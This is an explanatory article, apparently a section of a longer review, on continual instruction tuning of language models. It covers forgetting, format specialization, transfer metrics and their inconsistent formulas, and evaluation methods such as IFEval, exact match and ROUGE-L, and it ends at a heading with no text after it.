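# Whether continually instruction-tuned language models keep following instructions and transfer knowledge between tasks

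## What continual instruction tuning is and what can go wrong

Continual instruction tuning teaches a language model new tasks after its main training is over. A developer trains the model on one task after another, stating each as an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to write a headline for a news story. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) includes maintaining performance on earlier tasks in its definition of the aim. This is the hard part, because every round of training changes the same numbers inside the model that its earlier abilities depend on, and the earlier training data is usually unavailable to repair the damage.

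### From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model is a neural network: in effect, a function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). Developers set those numbers in stages. In pre-training the model runs through an enormous body of text and predicts each token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, as

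$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A model fresh from pre-training has a lot of grammar and general knowledge, but all it does is continue text. Given an article and a request for a headline, it may simply go on with the article.

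Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training data are now pairs, a request $x_i$ and the response $y_i$ that the developer wants, and the loss is the same in kind but counts only the response: $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$, with $\theta$ for the weights and $N$ for the number of pairs. (Many chat models then go through a further stage, which uses people's preferences between answers.)

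Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on tasks that the developer has put into words, normally a great many of them at once. Here is an example from a headline task that Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan used in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022):

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Make a title for this article that begins with "protesters" |
| Input | A news item about five anti-nuclear protesters, under arrest after they tried to hold up the loading of a French Antarctic supply ship |
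| Output | protesters target french research ship |

The instruction can be longer than one line. In *CITB*, a benchmark for continual instruction tuning, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) mostly use a short definition of the task plus two worked examples. They write the model as a function $f: I^t \times \mathcal{X}^t \to \mathcal{Y}^t$, which takes the instruction for task $t$ and an input and returns an output. Developers train the model on a large mixture of such tasks, hoping it will also perform new tasks given only the instruction. Instruction-following means carrying out an instruction, including its format and constraints (the headline above has to begin with "protesters"), even when the instruction is unfamiliar.

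### When the tasks come one at a time

Continual instruction tuning trains a model on a sequence of tasks, $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_T$, called the task stream, whereas ordinary instruction tuning shuffles all the tasks together in a single run. When the model trains on a new task, the data for earlier tasks are mostly or entirely unavailable. Zhang and colleagues allow a small memory of old examples, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the historical data as inaccessible or available only in a restricted form. Privacy rules can forbid keeping the old data, retraining on everything costs too much, and people who download a finished model seldom get its training data. The simplest procedure, sequential fine-tuning, trains on each task in turn without any measure to prevent forgetting.

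Streams differ a good deal. Scialom and colleagues started from T0, a model already trained jointly on 50 datasets, and added eight language generation tasks, including writing haiku and tweets in the style of a given celebrity. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained chat models on a stream of eight datasets with less in common, including school science questions, Python code, summaries of city council meetings and simplified German news. Both studies started with models that could already follow instructions. This matters because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a model without this preparation may struggle to understand instructions if it trains on only one task at a time.

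After the last stage of training, one model has to handle all the tasks. Users don't know which stage their request belongs to, or whether it belongs to any. Keeping a separate copy of the model for each task would avoid forgetting, but it would defeat the purpose of a general model, which is to handle even requests it wasn't trained for.

Hou and colleagues note that continual instruction tuning resembles the usual development of a chat model, which goes through supervised fine-tuning, then one or more rounds of training on preferences or rewards, then a series of revised versions. Each round may weaken what the model learned in earlier ones.

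### Three kinds of loss

In a stream of two tasks, a model might learn to write headlines in stage one, as above, and stance classification in stage two, which means judging whether a text is for or against something. In an example from *SAE-FD* (2026), a paper about a method for reducing forgetting, the target is "Wearing Face Masks", the text calls masks essential for public health, and the model has to choose from "favor", "against" and "none". The right answer is "favor". Every answer in the stage-two training data is one of those three words.

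Suppose we now test the model on headlines again, and it writes worse ones than it did after stage one. A large drop in performance on earlier tasks or abilities after training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting, though usage varies a little. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the term to any drop, while Chen and colleagues apply it to a sharp one. Hou and colleagues explain catastrophic forgetting by interference, in which an update that improves the new task can disturb the internal representations that supported the old one.

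General abilities, such as arithmetic or answering questions about a passage, may also decline. Neither stage was about these abilities, so retesting the model on headlines and stances would not reveal the decline, and separate tests are needed to detect it.

The model may also answer every request with a class label, returning "favor" when asked for a headline or "none" when asked for a recipe. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) report that a model trained on true-or-false questions summarized a report about a Formula One race as "True". They call this effect format specialization. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also saw it when they asked models just trained on classification for summaries, though this was partly because their prompts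 began with the same characters for every task. In a milder case, from *InstructReplay* (2026), a model trained on short factual answers replied in one sentence and didn't follow an instruction to write in lowercase.

Of these losses, only the replacement of answers with class labels is plainly a loss of instruction-following. A model that writes a bad headline may have become worse at working out what an article is about, or it may have kept that skill and stopped attending to the constraint in the request. A lower arithmetic score is also ambiguous, because a model that has picked up the habit of very short answers will leave out its working and get more sums wrong, even if its knowledge of arithmetic hasn't changed. But a model that answers "favor" when asked for a headline has not followed the instruction, whether or not it can still write headlines.

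Scores on old tasks can overstate how much a model has forgotten. In one of Wang and colleagues' *TRACE* runs, accuracy at classifying sentences about monetary policy dropped from 0.735 to 0 after training on science questions, then returned to 0.595 after training on arithmetic. Arithmetic problems don't teach a model to classify these sentences, so it had presumably kept most of the skill. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) goes further and concludes that models tend to forget how to follow instructions rather than what they know about the world, a claim that needs separate experiments.

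Conversely, a correct answer can be mistaken for evidence that the model followed the instruction. After stage two the model answers stance questions correctly, but it would score just as well on them if it classified the stance of every input regardless of the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) makes the related criticism that instruction-tuning research has mainly tested whether models can perform new tasks, with less attention to whether they can override a familiar task when told to.

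### Why an instruction might protect a model

If the same news article appeared in both stages without an instruction, the model would have to produce a headline for it in stage one and a stance label in stage two. One input can't reliably lead to two different outputs, so learning the second task would have to overwrite the first. Instructions remove this conflict because the article with a request for a title is a different input from the article with a request for a stance. In principle, the model could then learn the second task without forgetting the first.

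Some evidence supports this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the instructions in a stream of 38 tasks with bare task codes, the average drop in score on earlier tasks grew from 2.8 points to 30.3. But each code still uniquely identified its task, so identifying the task can't be the only way instructions reduce forgetting. The description or the worked examples that came with it must also have helped, perhaps by connecting the task to things the model had already learned.

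### Why a constant instruction can be ignored

The instruction hardly changes within a stage. Every stance example has the same instruction, so the instruction gives no information about which label is right. A model that ignores the instruction and uses only the text can reach the same low loss as a model that uses both.

Robotics researchers have set this out most clearly, since their systems choose an action from a camera image and a verbal command, and often the image alone gives the command away. *CAST* (2025) starts from the expectation that a model will attend to language when the language adds something about the action that the observation lacks. *LangForce* (2026) has the same idea as an inequality. With $\ell$ for the instruction, $x$ for the rest of the input and $y$ for the output,

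$$I(\ell; y \mid x) \le H(\ell \mid x).$$

The left side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the output when the input is already known. The right side is an entropy, which measures the uncertainty about the instruction given the same input. If a stage has only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, so the left side must be zero too.

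Rewording the stance request doesn't help. Ten paraphrases would make the right side positive, but the left side would stay at zero because the correct label doesn't change. Mixing the two tasks helps only when the input doesn't reveal which task to do. If all the headline inputs are long articles and all the stance inputs are short posts, the model can tell the tasks apart by length without using the instruction.

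Unlike the stance task in stage two, the headline task in stage one rewards a model for using the instruction. The headline instruction names a keyword and, in the full dataset, also specifies whether the keyword goes at the beginning, at the end or anywhere in the headline. A reader couldn't reliably guess any of this from the article.

This doesn't prove that a model will stop using instructions. The inequality describes what the training data reward, but a real model already responds to instructions when it enters stage two, and stance training neither reinforces nor directly penalizes that behavior. Both outcomes occur. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compared two robot policies, trained with different recipes, on scenes whose layout predicted the task. One policy ignored the instruction, while the other still used it.

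A language model may be pushed towards class labels because their format is so quick to learn. All the answers in a classification task look alike, so every example pulls the weights in the same direction. In their work on format specialization, Wang and colleagues checked this with randomly shuffled labels, which can teach a model only the format. At the start of training, the updates were almost the same as with the correct labels.

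Narrow training can apparently bring out a general ability to follow instructions as well as suppress it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a pre-trained model on one narrow task, such as writing poems or solving maths word problems, can make it follow quite different kinds of instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning may also teach models less about reading instructions than its name suggests. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), reducing the definition of a classification task to its permitted outputs made so little difference that models may have been using nothing else in the definition.

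### The usual defences

Replay mixes a small store of earlier examples into the training data for a new task. Scialom and colleagues kept 1% of the examples, or 1,000 from a dataset of 100,000. Replay trains the model on old tasks again and restores variety in the instructions, so that ignoring them raises the training loss again.

Regularization adds a penalty to the loss without changing the training data. The penalty grows as training changes weights that were important for earlier tasks. Another approach freezes the original model and adds separate parameters for each task, such as a small module between existing layers. This protects each task from training on the others, but the tasks share less of what they learn, and the system has to choose the right parameters for each request.

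LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, also keeps the original weights fixed. It trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to the original weight matrices, which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. LoRA does not in itself protect against forgetting, because if successive tasks train the same small matrices, later tasks can overwrite what earlier ones stored there.

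*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists the main drawbacks of each defence for language models: replay may need data that is no longer available, regularization can take extra storage and computation, and methods that change the architecture often require task-specific parts.

### Two questions

How much protection a model needs against forgetting has to be measured. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes the forgetting that instruction tuning causes as low to moderate under current training practice, which is much less severe than a model becoming able to say only "True".

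One question is whether a model still follows instructions after training on a stream of tasks. After the stance classification stage, can it still write a headline when asked, begin the headline with "protesters" if told to, and handle a type of request that was in no stage? Good scores on the tasks in the stream do not answer this, because a model could do well on all of them and fail at everything else.

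The other question is whether the tasks help one another. Training on headline writing might make stance classification easier to learn, because both depend on working out what a text is about. This effect of earlier tasks on a later one is called forward transfer. Training on stance classification might also make the model's headlines better or worse. The effect of a later task on earlier ones is called backward transfer, and it is called forgetting when it is negative.

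## How forgetting, transfer and instruction-following are measured

In most studies of forgetting and transfer, researchers set aside test questions for every task in the stream and test the model on all the tasks after each stage of training, including those it hasn't reached yet. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed this procedure for image classifiers, along with three summary measures, in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Researchers working on language models adopted the procedure and measures but changed some of the formulas without changing the names, so two papers could report forward transfer for the same model and disagree on whether it was positive or negative.

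### The score matrix

Let $a_{j,i}$ be the model's score on task $i$ after training on task $j$, with $j=0$ for the model before the stream begins. Together these scores form the score matrix. Here is an invented one for a stream of three tasks, with scores out of 100:

| When tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| After task 1 | **70** | 35 | 28 |
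| After task 2 | 60 | **75** | 40 |
| After task 3 | 55 | 72 | **80** |

The bold scores are those the model reached directly after training on the task in question. The scores below them show what later training did to the task, and the scores above them show how well the model did the task before training on it. Some measures also need a solo model for each task, which starts from the same model but trains on that task alone. Suppose the solo models for tasks 2 and 3 score 78 and 82. (Task 1 needs no extra run, since the model has trained on nothing else by the end of stage one.)

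The simplest summary is the final average:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i} = \frac{55+72+80}{3} = 69.$$

This is how good the finished model is at the tasks in the stream. A low value could mean that the model forgot some tasks or that it never learned them properly. Backward transfer separates the two by comparing each task's final score with its score directly after its own stage:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\right) = \frac{(55-70)+(72-75)}{2} = -9.$$

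The sum leaves out the last task because no training followed it. The average loss is 9 points, although task 1 lost 15 and task 2 lost only 3.

In *TRACE*, Wang and colleagues print the formula with $T$ in place of $T-1$, which gives −6 for the same matrix. The last task would add zero to the sum, so this result equals the final average (69) minus the average of the bold scores (75), and it shows how many points forgetting has taken off the final average. With the eight tasks in TRACE, dividing by $T$ makes every figure an eighth smaller than dividing by $T-1$. *SAE-FD* trains models on the same stream but divides by seven, so readers have to convert the figures before comparing the two papers.

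Backward transfer is hard to interpret without the final average accuracy, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning little. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested their methods on images of handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle for each task. When they trained a separate small network for each rotation, later tasks could not overwrite earlier ones, so backward transfer was zero. But the average accuracy was only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the method they proposed.

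Some researchers measure forgetting from a task's best score instead of its first. Chen and colleagues define the forgetting rate as

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\ \max_{i\le k\le T-1}\left(a_{k,i}-a_{T,i}\right).$$

In the invented matrix, both earlier tasks peaked right after their own stage, so the forgetting rate is 9, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. In real matrices, the two measures can differ by more than sign. In one from *SAE-FD*, accuracy at classifying sentences about monetary policy was 69.8% right after that task's own stage, peaked at 72.4% four stages later and ended at 70.6%. Backward transfer for this task is +0.8, an apparent small improvement, while the drop from the peak is 1.8. I would not read much into either number, because the test had 500 questions, and at an accuracy near 70% the standard error is about 2 points. The highest of several noisy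 scores also tends to be high partly by luck, so measuring from the peak exaggerates forgetting.

### Forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure of forward transfer takes the score on each task just before the model trains on it and subtracts $\bar{b}_i$, the score of a network with random weights:

$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(a_{i-1,i}-\bar{b}_i\right).$$

For an image classifier, $\bar{b}_i$ is roughly the accuracy of guessing. Positive forward transfer therefore requires the model to do better than guessing on a task it has never trained on (zero-shot). Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested that a description of the task might make this possible, and instructions provide one. They expected little forward transfer in their own experiments because those identified tasks only by number.

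The random baseline makes less sense for language models, because one with random weights writes gibberish and scores about zero on most tests. Zhang and colleagues drop the baseline. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) instead subtracts the starting model's score, as does one of two versions in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026). Chen and colleagues subtract the score of a model trained only on the task being measured. *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) also uses a model trained on one task, but compares it with the score after training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, subtract the score before training from the score after it.

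With $s_i$ for the solo model's score, the invented matrix gives these results, each an average over tasks 2 and 3:

| Quantity averaged | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{i-1,i}$ | 37.5 | How well the model does a task before training on it |
| $a_{i-1,i}-a_{0,i}$ | +15 | How much the earlier tasks changed that score |
| $a_{i-1,i}-s_i$ | −42.5 | How far the model, before training on a task, falls short of a model trained on it |
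| $a_{i,i}-s_i$ | −2.5 | Whether the earlier tasks raised or lowered the score that training on the task reaches |
| $a_{i,i}-a_{i-1,i}$ | +40 | How much the model gained from training on the task itself |

The starting model already averaged 22.5 on the two tasks, so the raw score of 37.5 doesn't really measure transfer. Raw scores can still be used to compare training methods that start from the same model, because subtracting the same baseline from each wouldn't change the differences between them. Zhang and colleagues mostly compare methods this way, but they also include models that skipped the initial instruction tuning, and raw scores don't allow a fair comparison with those.

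Values calculated this way, like the −42.5, will almost always be negative, even when the earlier tasks help a lot. A value is positive only if a model does a task better without training on it than another model does after training on it. Chen and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that earlier knowledge speeds up the learning of new tasks, but the formula doesn't include any score from during or after that learning. The result would still be −42.5 if the first task had made the second one twice as quick to learn.

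The −2.5 is the most useful figure for a developer deciding whether to train on the tasks in sequence or separately. The solo model and the model in the stream started from the same weights and have seen the same data for the task, so the difference between them comes from the earlier stages. *Towards Lifelong Learning of Large Language Models*, however, specifies a solo model that starts from random weights. With a language model, this would count everything learned in pre-training as a gain from the stream.

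The +15 and −2.5 are compatible. The earlier tasks gave the model a head start on the later ones, but it ended up slightly worse at them than if it had skipped the earlier tasks. Neither figure measures how quickly the model learned. To measure speed, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing the model several times within each stage, which turns each column of the matrix into a learning curve.

Kim and colleagues state that their measure differs from zero-shot transfer and describe it as a gain in plasticity, the ability to keep learning. It can fall when earlier tasks help. If task 1 had raised the score on task 2 to 60 instead of 35 before training on task 2, the gain on task 2 would shrink from 40 points to 15. The measure also contains $a_{i,i}$, which appears in backward transfer with the opposite sign. A model that scores unusually well directly after training will therefore appear both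 more plastic and more forgetful, so part of any trade-off between the two measures comes from this shared term.

Printed formulas also need checking against the definitions they accompany. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes forward transfer as the ability to do a new task before any training on it, but its formula uses the final scores $a_{T,i}$. Code that follows the printed formula would therefore count what the model learned from the task's own training data as transfer from other tasks.

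Even a good formula can't detect transfer if the task leaves no room for it. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, propose checking this first by measuring a task's headroom:

$$\text{headroom}_t(N) = S_t(N_{\max}) - S_t(N),$$

where $S_t(N)$ is the score after training on $N$ of the task's own examples and $N_{\max}$ is ten times the normal allowance. If ten times as much of the right data barely improves the score, data from other tasks is unlikely to do better. On a widely used suite of 15 classification tasks, the extra data raised accuracy by only 0.02 on average for a model with half a billion parameters. A finding of no forward transfer on that suite would say little about whether such a model can transfer knowledge.

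Meng and colleagues also express gains as the number of training examples the model would otherwise need, which makes the gains easier to interpret. On one arithmetic task with only ten examples, mixing in data from a well-chosen earlier task raised accuracy by 0.066. Without the extra data, the model would have needed about 20 arithmetic examples to do as well.

### Distance in the stream

In *ConTinTin*, Yin, Li and Xiong (2022) measure transfer separately for each distance $i$, counted in tasks, because a single backward transfer figure doesn't distinguish a task learned one stage ago from one learned twenty stages ago.

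To measure backward transfer at a distance of ten, researchers put a task somewhere in a stream, say fifth, and test the model on it right after training on it. They then train the model on ten more tasks and test it on the original task again. The difference between the two scores is one observation. They repeat this with other randomly chosen tasks around it, do the same for every other task, and average all the differences.

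Measuring forward transfer at a distance of ten tasks requires two training streams. In one, the model learns a task after four others, and in the other it learns the same task after those four and ten more. Both scores are taken right after the model trains on the task, so the difference between them is the effect of the ten extra tasks. Because both scores are for the same task, the comparison doesn't need a model trained on that task alone or a random baseline.

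The invented matrix gives a rough version of the backward measure. At a distance of one, task 1 changed by −10 and task 2 by −3, an average of −6.5. At a distance of two there is only task 1, with −15. The larger drop may mean that forgetting grows with distance, or just that task 1 is easier to forget than task 2. Yin and colleagues' random streams are meant to average out such differences between tasks, but they require many more training runs.

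Task order can have a large effect on results. Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5-Large on a stream of text classification tasks, using LoRA with no protection against forgetting. The final average was 34.48 with one task order and 55.79 with another. Researchers who test only one order can't separate the effect of their training method from the effect of the order.

### Scores relative to an upper bound

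Averaging also counts a point the same on every task, even when the tasks are scored differently. In the *SAE-FD* matrix, the highest score on science questions is 82.4, which is a percentage of correct answers. The highest score on simplifying German news is 22.5, which measures overlap with a reference text. If the science score fell from its highest value to zero, the average over eight tasks would drop by 10.3 points, while the same fall on the German task would lower it by only 2.8.

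Scialom and colleagues trained Continual-T0 on eight text-generation tasks and needed different measures for different tasks. They scored simplification with two standard metrics and headlines with a third, and designed their own measures for other tasks. Their haiku measure combined the number of lines and syllables, the similarity to a reference poem, and whether the requested topic appeared. For tweets in the style of a celebrity, they trained a classifier to guess the author.

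To put these scores on one scale, they divided each by the score of a model trained only on that task, which they called the upper bound. In the invented matrix, the final scores become 55/70, 72/78 and 80/82, or 0.79, 0.92 and 0.98. A value near 1 means that learning the other tasks has hardly lowered the model's score on this one.

A model that benefits from other tasks can exceed the upper bound, so the bound is not strict. The ratio also depends on how a score treats bad answers. If even a useless answer gets 60 points and the solo model gets 80, the ratio can't fall below 0.75, and a complete failure will look like a moderate decline. Confusingly, Scialom and colleagues use the name "relative gain" both for this ratio and, in another experiment, for the percentage change from the starting model. A model that has lost nothing scores 1 on the ratio and 0 on the percentage change.

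### Changes in abilities outside the stream

Everything so far concerns the tasks in the stream. Wang and colleagues designed TRACE to detect damage elsewhere as well, with three measures that share one formula:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i}-R_{0,i}\right).$$

Here $R_{0,i}$ is the original model's score on test $i$, $R_{t,i}$ is the model's score after training on $t$ tasks, and $M$ is the number of tests. The original model is the baseline because the task stream did not teach the abilities being tested.

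Six standard benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to questions in 11 languages, measure general ability. Their average can hide large changes in individual scores. In one run, it fell by only 2.58 points because gains in reading comprehension and multilingual questions offset a drop of more than 22 points in mathematics.

Wang and colleagues tested instruction-following with 475 requests from two collections, covering areas such as emails, programming and questions from online forums. They tested safety with 178 requests for hateful content. The formula requires scores from before and after training, but they instead had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, and used the share of wins to approximate the change.

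### Ways to test instruction-following

The oldest of the usual tests uses held-out tasks, which never appear in training. Zhang and colleagues used 119 such tasks from 12 categories, and Scialom and colleagues used 12 datasets covering four kinds of task. The model has only the instruction to guide it, so a good score is evidence that it can follow instructions.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the instruction contains and how unfamiliar the task is. After training on a stream of 38 tasks, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 35.9 on held-out tasks when the instructions included their usual worked examples and 23.6 when they contained only definitions, so a good part of the higher score may come from imitating the examples. They also found that a model did better on new tasks when its earlier training had covered the same categories, so a held-out sentiment task is a weak test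 for a model that has already trained on five other sentiment tasks.

A lower score on held-out tasks, like a worse headline, doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge or stopped attending to the instruction.

Judged win rates are closer to ordinary use. A judge, who may be a person or a strong language model, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works for requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a polite email to a landlord. It also gives some credit for partly following an instruction, which a right-or-wrong score does not.

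The judge compares overall quality, so an answer can lose because it is dull, brief or mistaken even if it does exactly what the request asked. Narrow training often makes answers shorter, and if the judge favors long answers, the model will lose many comparisons for reasons unrelated to following instructions. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. A model that wins 20% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 50% has a win rate of 20%, or 35% if a tie counts as half a win. Two equally good models could each win only 10% of comparisons and tie the other 80%, so a low win rate is not in itself a sign of decline.

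IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, uses a program instead of a judge to check answers. Each of its roughly 500 prompts contains one or more of 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Suppose a prompt asks for a headline that begins with "protesters", has fewer than eight words and is entirely in lowercase, and the model's headline meets only the first two constraints. The headline scores two out of three when IFEval counts instructions, but zero when it counts prompts, because a prompt counts only if all its constraints are met. A strict version of the score checks the answer as written. A loose version also accepts an answer that would pass without its formatting or its first or last line, so a model isn't penalized for opening with "Here is your headline:".

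Of the three approaches, IFEval comes closest to testing instruction-following separately from knowledge, because a model needs to know very little to avoid commas. But the program doesn't check whether the answer makes sense, so "protesters protesters protesters" would pass all three constraints on the headline. A model that has collapsed into answering "favor" to everything would still satisfy a request for lowercase or for no commas, but it would fail on minimum lengths and required keywords. It therefore helps to look at the results for each kind of constraint as well as the total.

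### How exact match turns format into forgetting

The scores in a matrix also depend on how a program marks the answers. *SAE-FD* describes the marking rules for TRACE, which has eight tasks. On four of them (stance, monetary policy and two kinds of arithmetic), the model's output must match the reference answer exactly. On science questions, only the first character has to match. For Python code, the program measures how many edits separate the output from the reference, and for the two summarization and simplification tasks it uses ROUGE-L.

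Exact match is so strict that a change in answer format alone can look like forgetting. Suppose a model must label 100 sentences about monetary policy "hawkish" (in favor of higher interest rates), "dovish" or "neutral". After training on this task, it labels 74 of them correctly and scores 74. It then trains on a task with full-sentence answers. It still judges the same 74 sentences correctly, but now writes "The statement is hawkish" instead of "hawkish", so its score falls to 0. Backward transfer for this task is −74, although the model classifies the sentences as well as before. If a later stage brings back one-word answers, the score will recover without any new training on monetary policy.

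This is a failure for a user who needs a one-word label, perhaps to feed into another program. But the failure is in the format, and the score is the same as for a model that can no longer recognize hawkish text.

The distortion also affects forward transfer. Meng and colleagues found that their starting models scored zero by exact match because they did not answer in the required format. If such a model first trains on stance classification and learns to answer with a single label, its score on monetary policy may rise before it has seen any examples of that task. Every formula that uses scores from before training on a task would count this rise as positive transfer, even though only the habit of answering in one word carried over.

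Marking by the first character, by contrast, can give credit by accident. An answer that opens with "Both objects are smooth" may count as a choice of option B.

### What ROUGE-L misses

Exact match is useless for summaries and headlines, since no two writers would produce the same one. ROUGE-L, the usual alternative, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both the output and the reference in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has $L$ words, the output $n$ and the reference $m$, the score in its common form is

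$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

The reference headline in the earlier example was "protesters target french research ship", and the instruction was to begin with "protesters". Here is how three other headlines would do, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Headline | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Begins with "protesters"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| activists target french research ship | 4 | 80 | No |
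| protesters defend french research ship | 4 | 80 | Yes |
| protesters held after bid to stop antarctic vessel | 1 | 15 | Yes |

The first headline breaks the instruction and the second reverses the meaning of the story, yet both get a ROUGE-L score of 80. The third is accurate and follows the instruction, but scores 15 because its wording differs from the reference headline. A model whose ROUGE-L falls may have become worse at writing headlines, or may have moved away from the style of the references.

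Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE-L for every task, including classification, so that they could average the scores. They cite evidence that it generally works for both classification and generation, but acknowledge that it may measure some tasks poorly. ROUGE-L only partly solves the format problem. If the reference is "favor" and the model writes "The author is in favor of masks", the score is 25, where exact match would give 0. Wrong answers can also score well. If the possible labels are "toxic" and "not toxic", choosing the wrong one scores 67.

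Meng and colleagues use neither rule for text-generation tasks and instead report the loss on the reference answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. The loss picks up small changes that word overlap would miss. However, the model normally predicts each word from the correct preceding words rather than its own. A model that would have answered "favor" has a high loss on the first word of the headline but may then predict the rest quite well, so the loss can understate how bad its own answer would be.

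### What the model can no longer express

Kim and colleagues show that measured forgetting depends heavily on how researchers get an answer out of a model. They trained small language models on streams of classification tasks that introduced new labels at each stage, then measured backward transfer in different ways. Backward transfer averaged −86.7, close to total forgetting, when generative models trained with plain sequential fine-tuning chose the labels themselves. The researchers also froze the trained networks and fitted a simple new classifier, called a probe, to their internal representations, which gave backward transfer close to zero for most models and training methods.

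A probe may overstate what a model retains, because it trains on labelled examples and may compensate for damage to the representations. Kim and colleagues therefore stayed closer to the original model by retraining only its last layer, which turns the internal representation into probabilities for the next token, before testing each task. Across three models, this raised the final average after sequential fine-tuning from 11 to 75, compared with 96 for models trained on all the tasks together. Backward transfer improved from −88 to −19.

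By this measure, around three quarters of the shortfall came from the last layer no longer matching the rest of the network. The remaining quarter was uneven, with almost no loss on one stream and a loss of about 44 points on another. Recovering these scores requires labelled data for each old task and knowing which task is coming, so someone using the finished model as it is would get the score of 11.

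## Task-stream experiments on early instruction-tuned models

Later research on continual instruction tuning builds on three studies from 2022 and 2023. Their models are old and small by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But their findings on replay conflict, and later experiments haven't resolved the disagreement. In one study, replay preserved a model's ability to do tasks it had never trained on, while in another, a model trained with replay ended up worse at such tasks than a model with no protection against forgetting.

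### Learning a task from its instruction

Yin and colleagues used 61 tasks from Natural Instructions, a dataset introduced in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2022) that pairs each task with the guidance given to the crowd workers who produced the original data. The tasks fall into six categories, including question writing, classification and minimal modification (making a small change to a text). The researchers first trained BART-base on five tasks with ordinary labelled examples, then taught it new tasks one at a time from their instructions. Each instruction contains a definition, some cautions and a few good and bad sample answers, which were the only training examples for the new tasks.

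Yin and colleagues' method, InstructionSpeak, adds two steps to sequential fine-tuning. The first, negative training, uses the bad answers. The researchers initially tried to make these less probable, but the model got worse, perhaps because a bad answer often shares words with the right one. One answer, "C i.e., color and shape of the rock", counted as bad only because it broke the rules of automatic grading. So they instead trained the model on the bad answers first, as if they were correct, and then on the good ones.

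The second step, history training, retrains the model on the instructions of earlier tasks before each new task, at a tenth of the usual learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights). Because the instructions include sample answers, this is a form of replay with a very small store of examples.

After training on 40 more tasks, the score on an earlier task had fallen by 9.46 ROUGE-L points with sequential fine-tuning and risen by 12.31 with InstructionSpeak. Part of InstructionSpeak's gain came from history training, which kept going back to each task's own examples, rather than from later tasks. Without history training, the gain was only 3.49 points. The repetition also explains why InstructionSpeak beat joint training on all the tasks, which was supposed to be an upper bound but gained 7.98 points. Joint training went through the data only three times.

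The standard deviations at this distance range from 14 to 20 points, which Yin and colleagues attribute to differences between the six categories. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, so the main contrast, a gap of nearly 22 points, probably holds. Even with only ten independent observations per method, that gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error. Smaller gaps are much less certain. LAMOL, an older method in which the model writes its own practice examples of earlier tasks, reached +7.21, and the experiment doesn't show that InstructionSpeak is better.

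The averages also obscure a large drop in classification scores. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues tested each category either right after training on it or after further training on the other five. InstructionSpeak scored 70.96 on classification in the first case and 7.51 in the second. Sequential fine-tuning and LAMOL also ended below 8. InstructionSpeak's average over all six categories fell from 42.93 to 32.66. Classification accounts for that whole drop, since the average of the other five rose slightly.

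Guessing between two labels would score about 50, so a score of 7.5 suggests the model had mostly stopped answering with a permitted label. Yin and colleagues suspect that classification depends heavily on knowing the set of labels, and that training on other categories misleads the model about that set. Classification was among the categories that benefited most in their main experiment, where the stream continued to include other classification tasks. Forgetting the answer format would explain both results, because each new classification task would restore the format. History training didn't prevent the collapse, even though it revisited the classification instructions.

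Mok, Do and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large-scale Lifelong Learning of In-context Instructions and How to Tackle It* that this study covers only tasks in the stream.

### Continual-T0 and one percent replay

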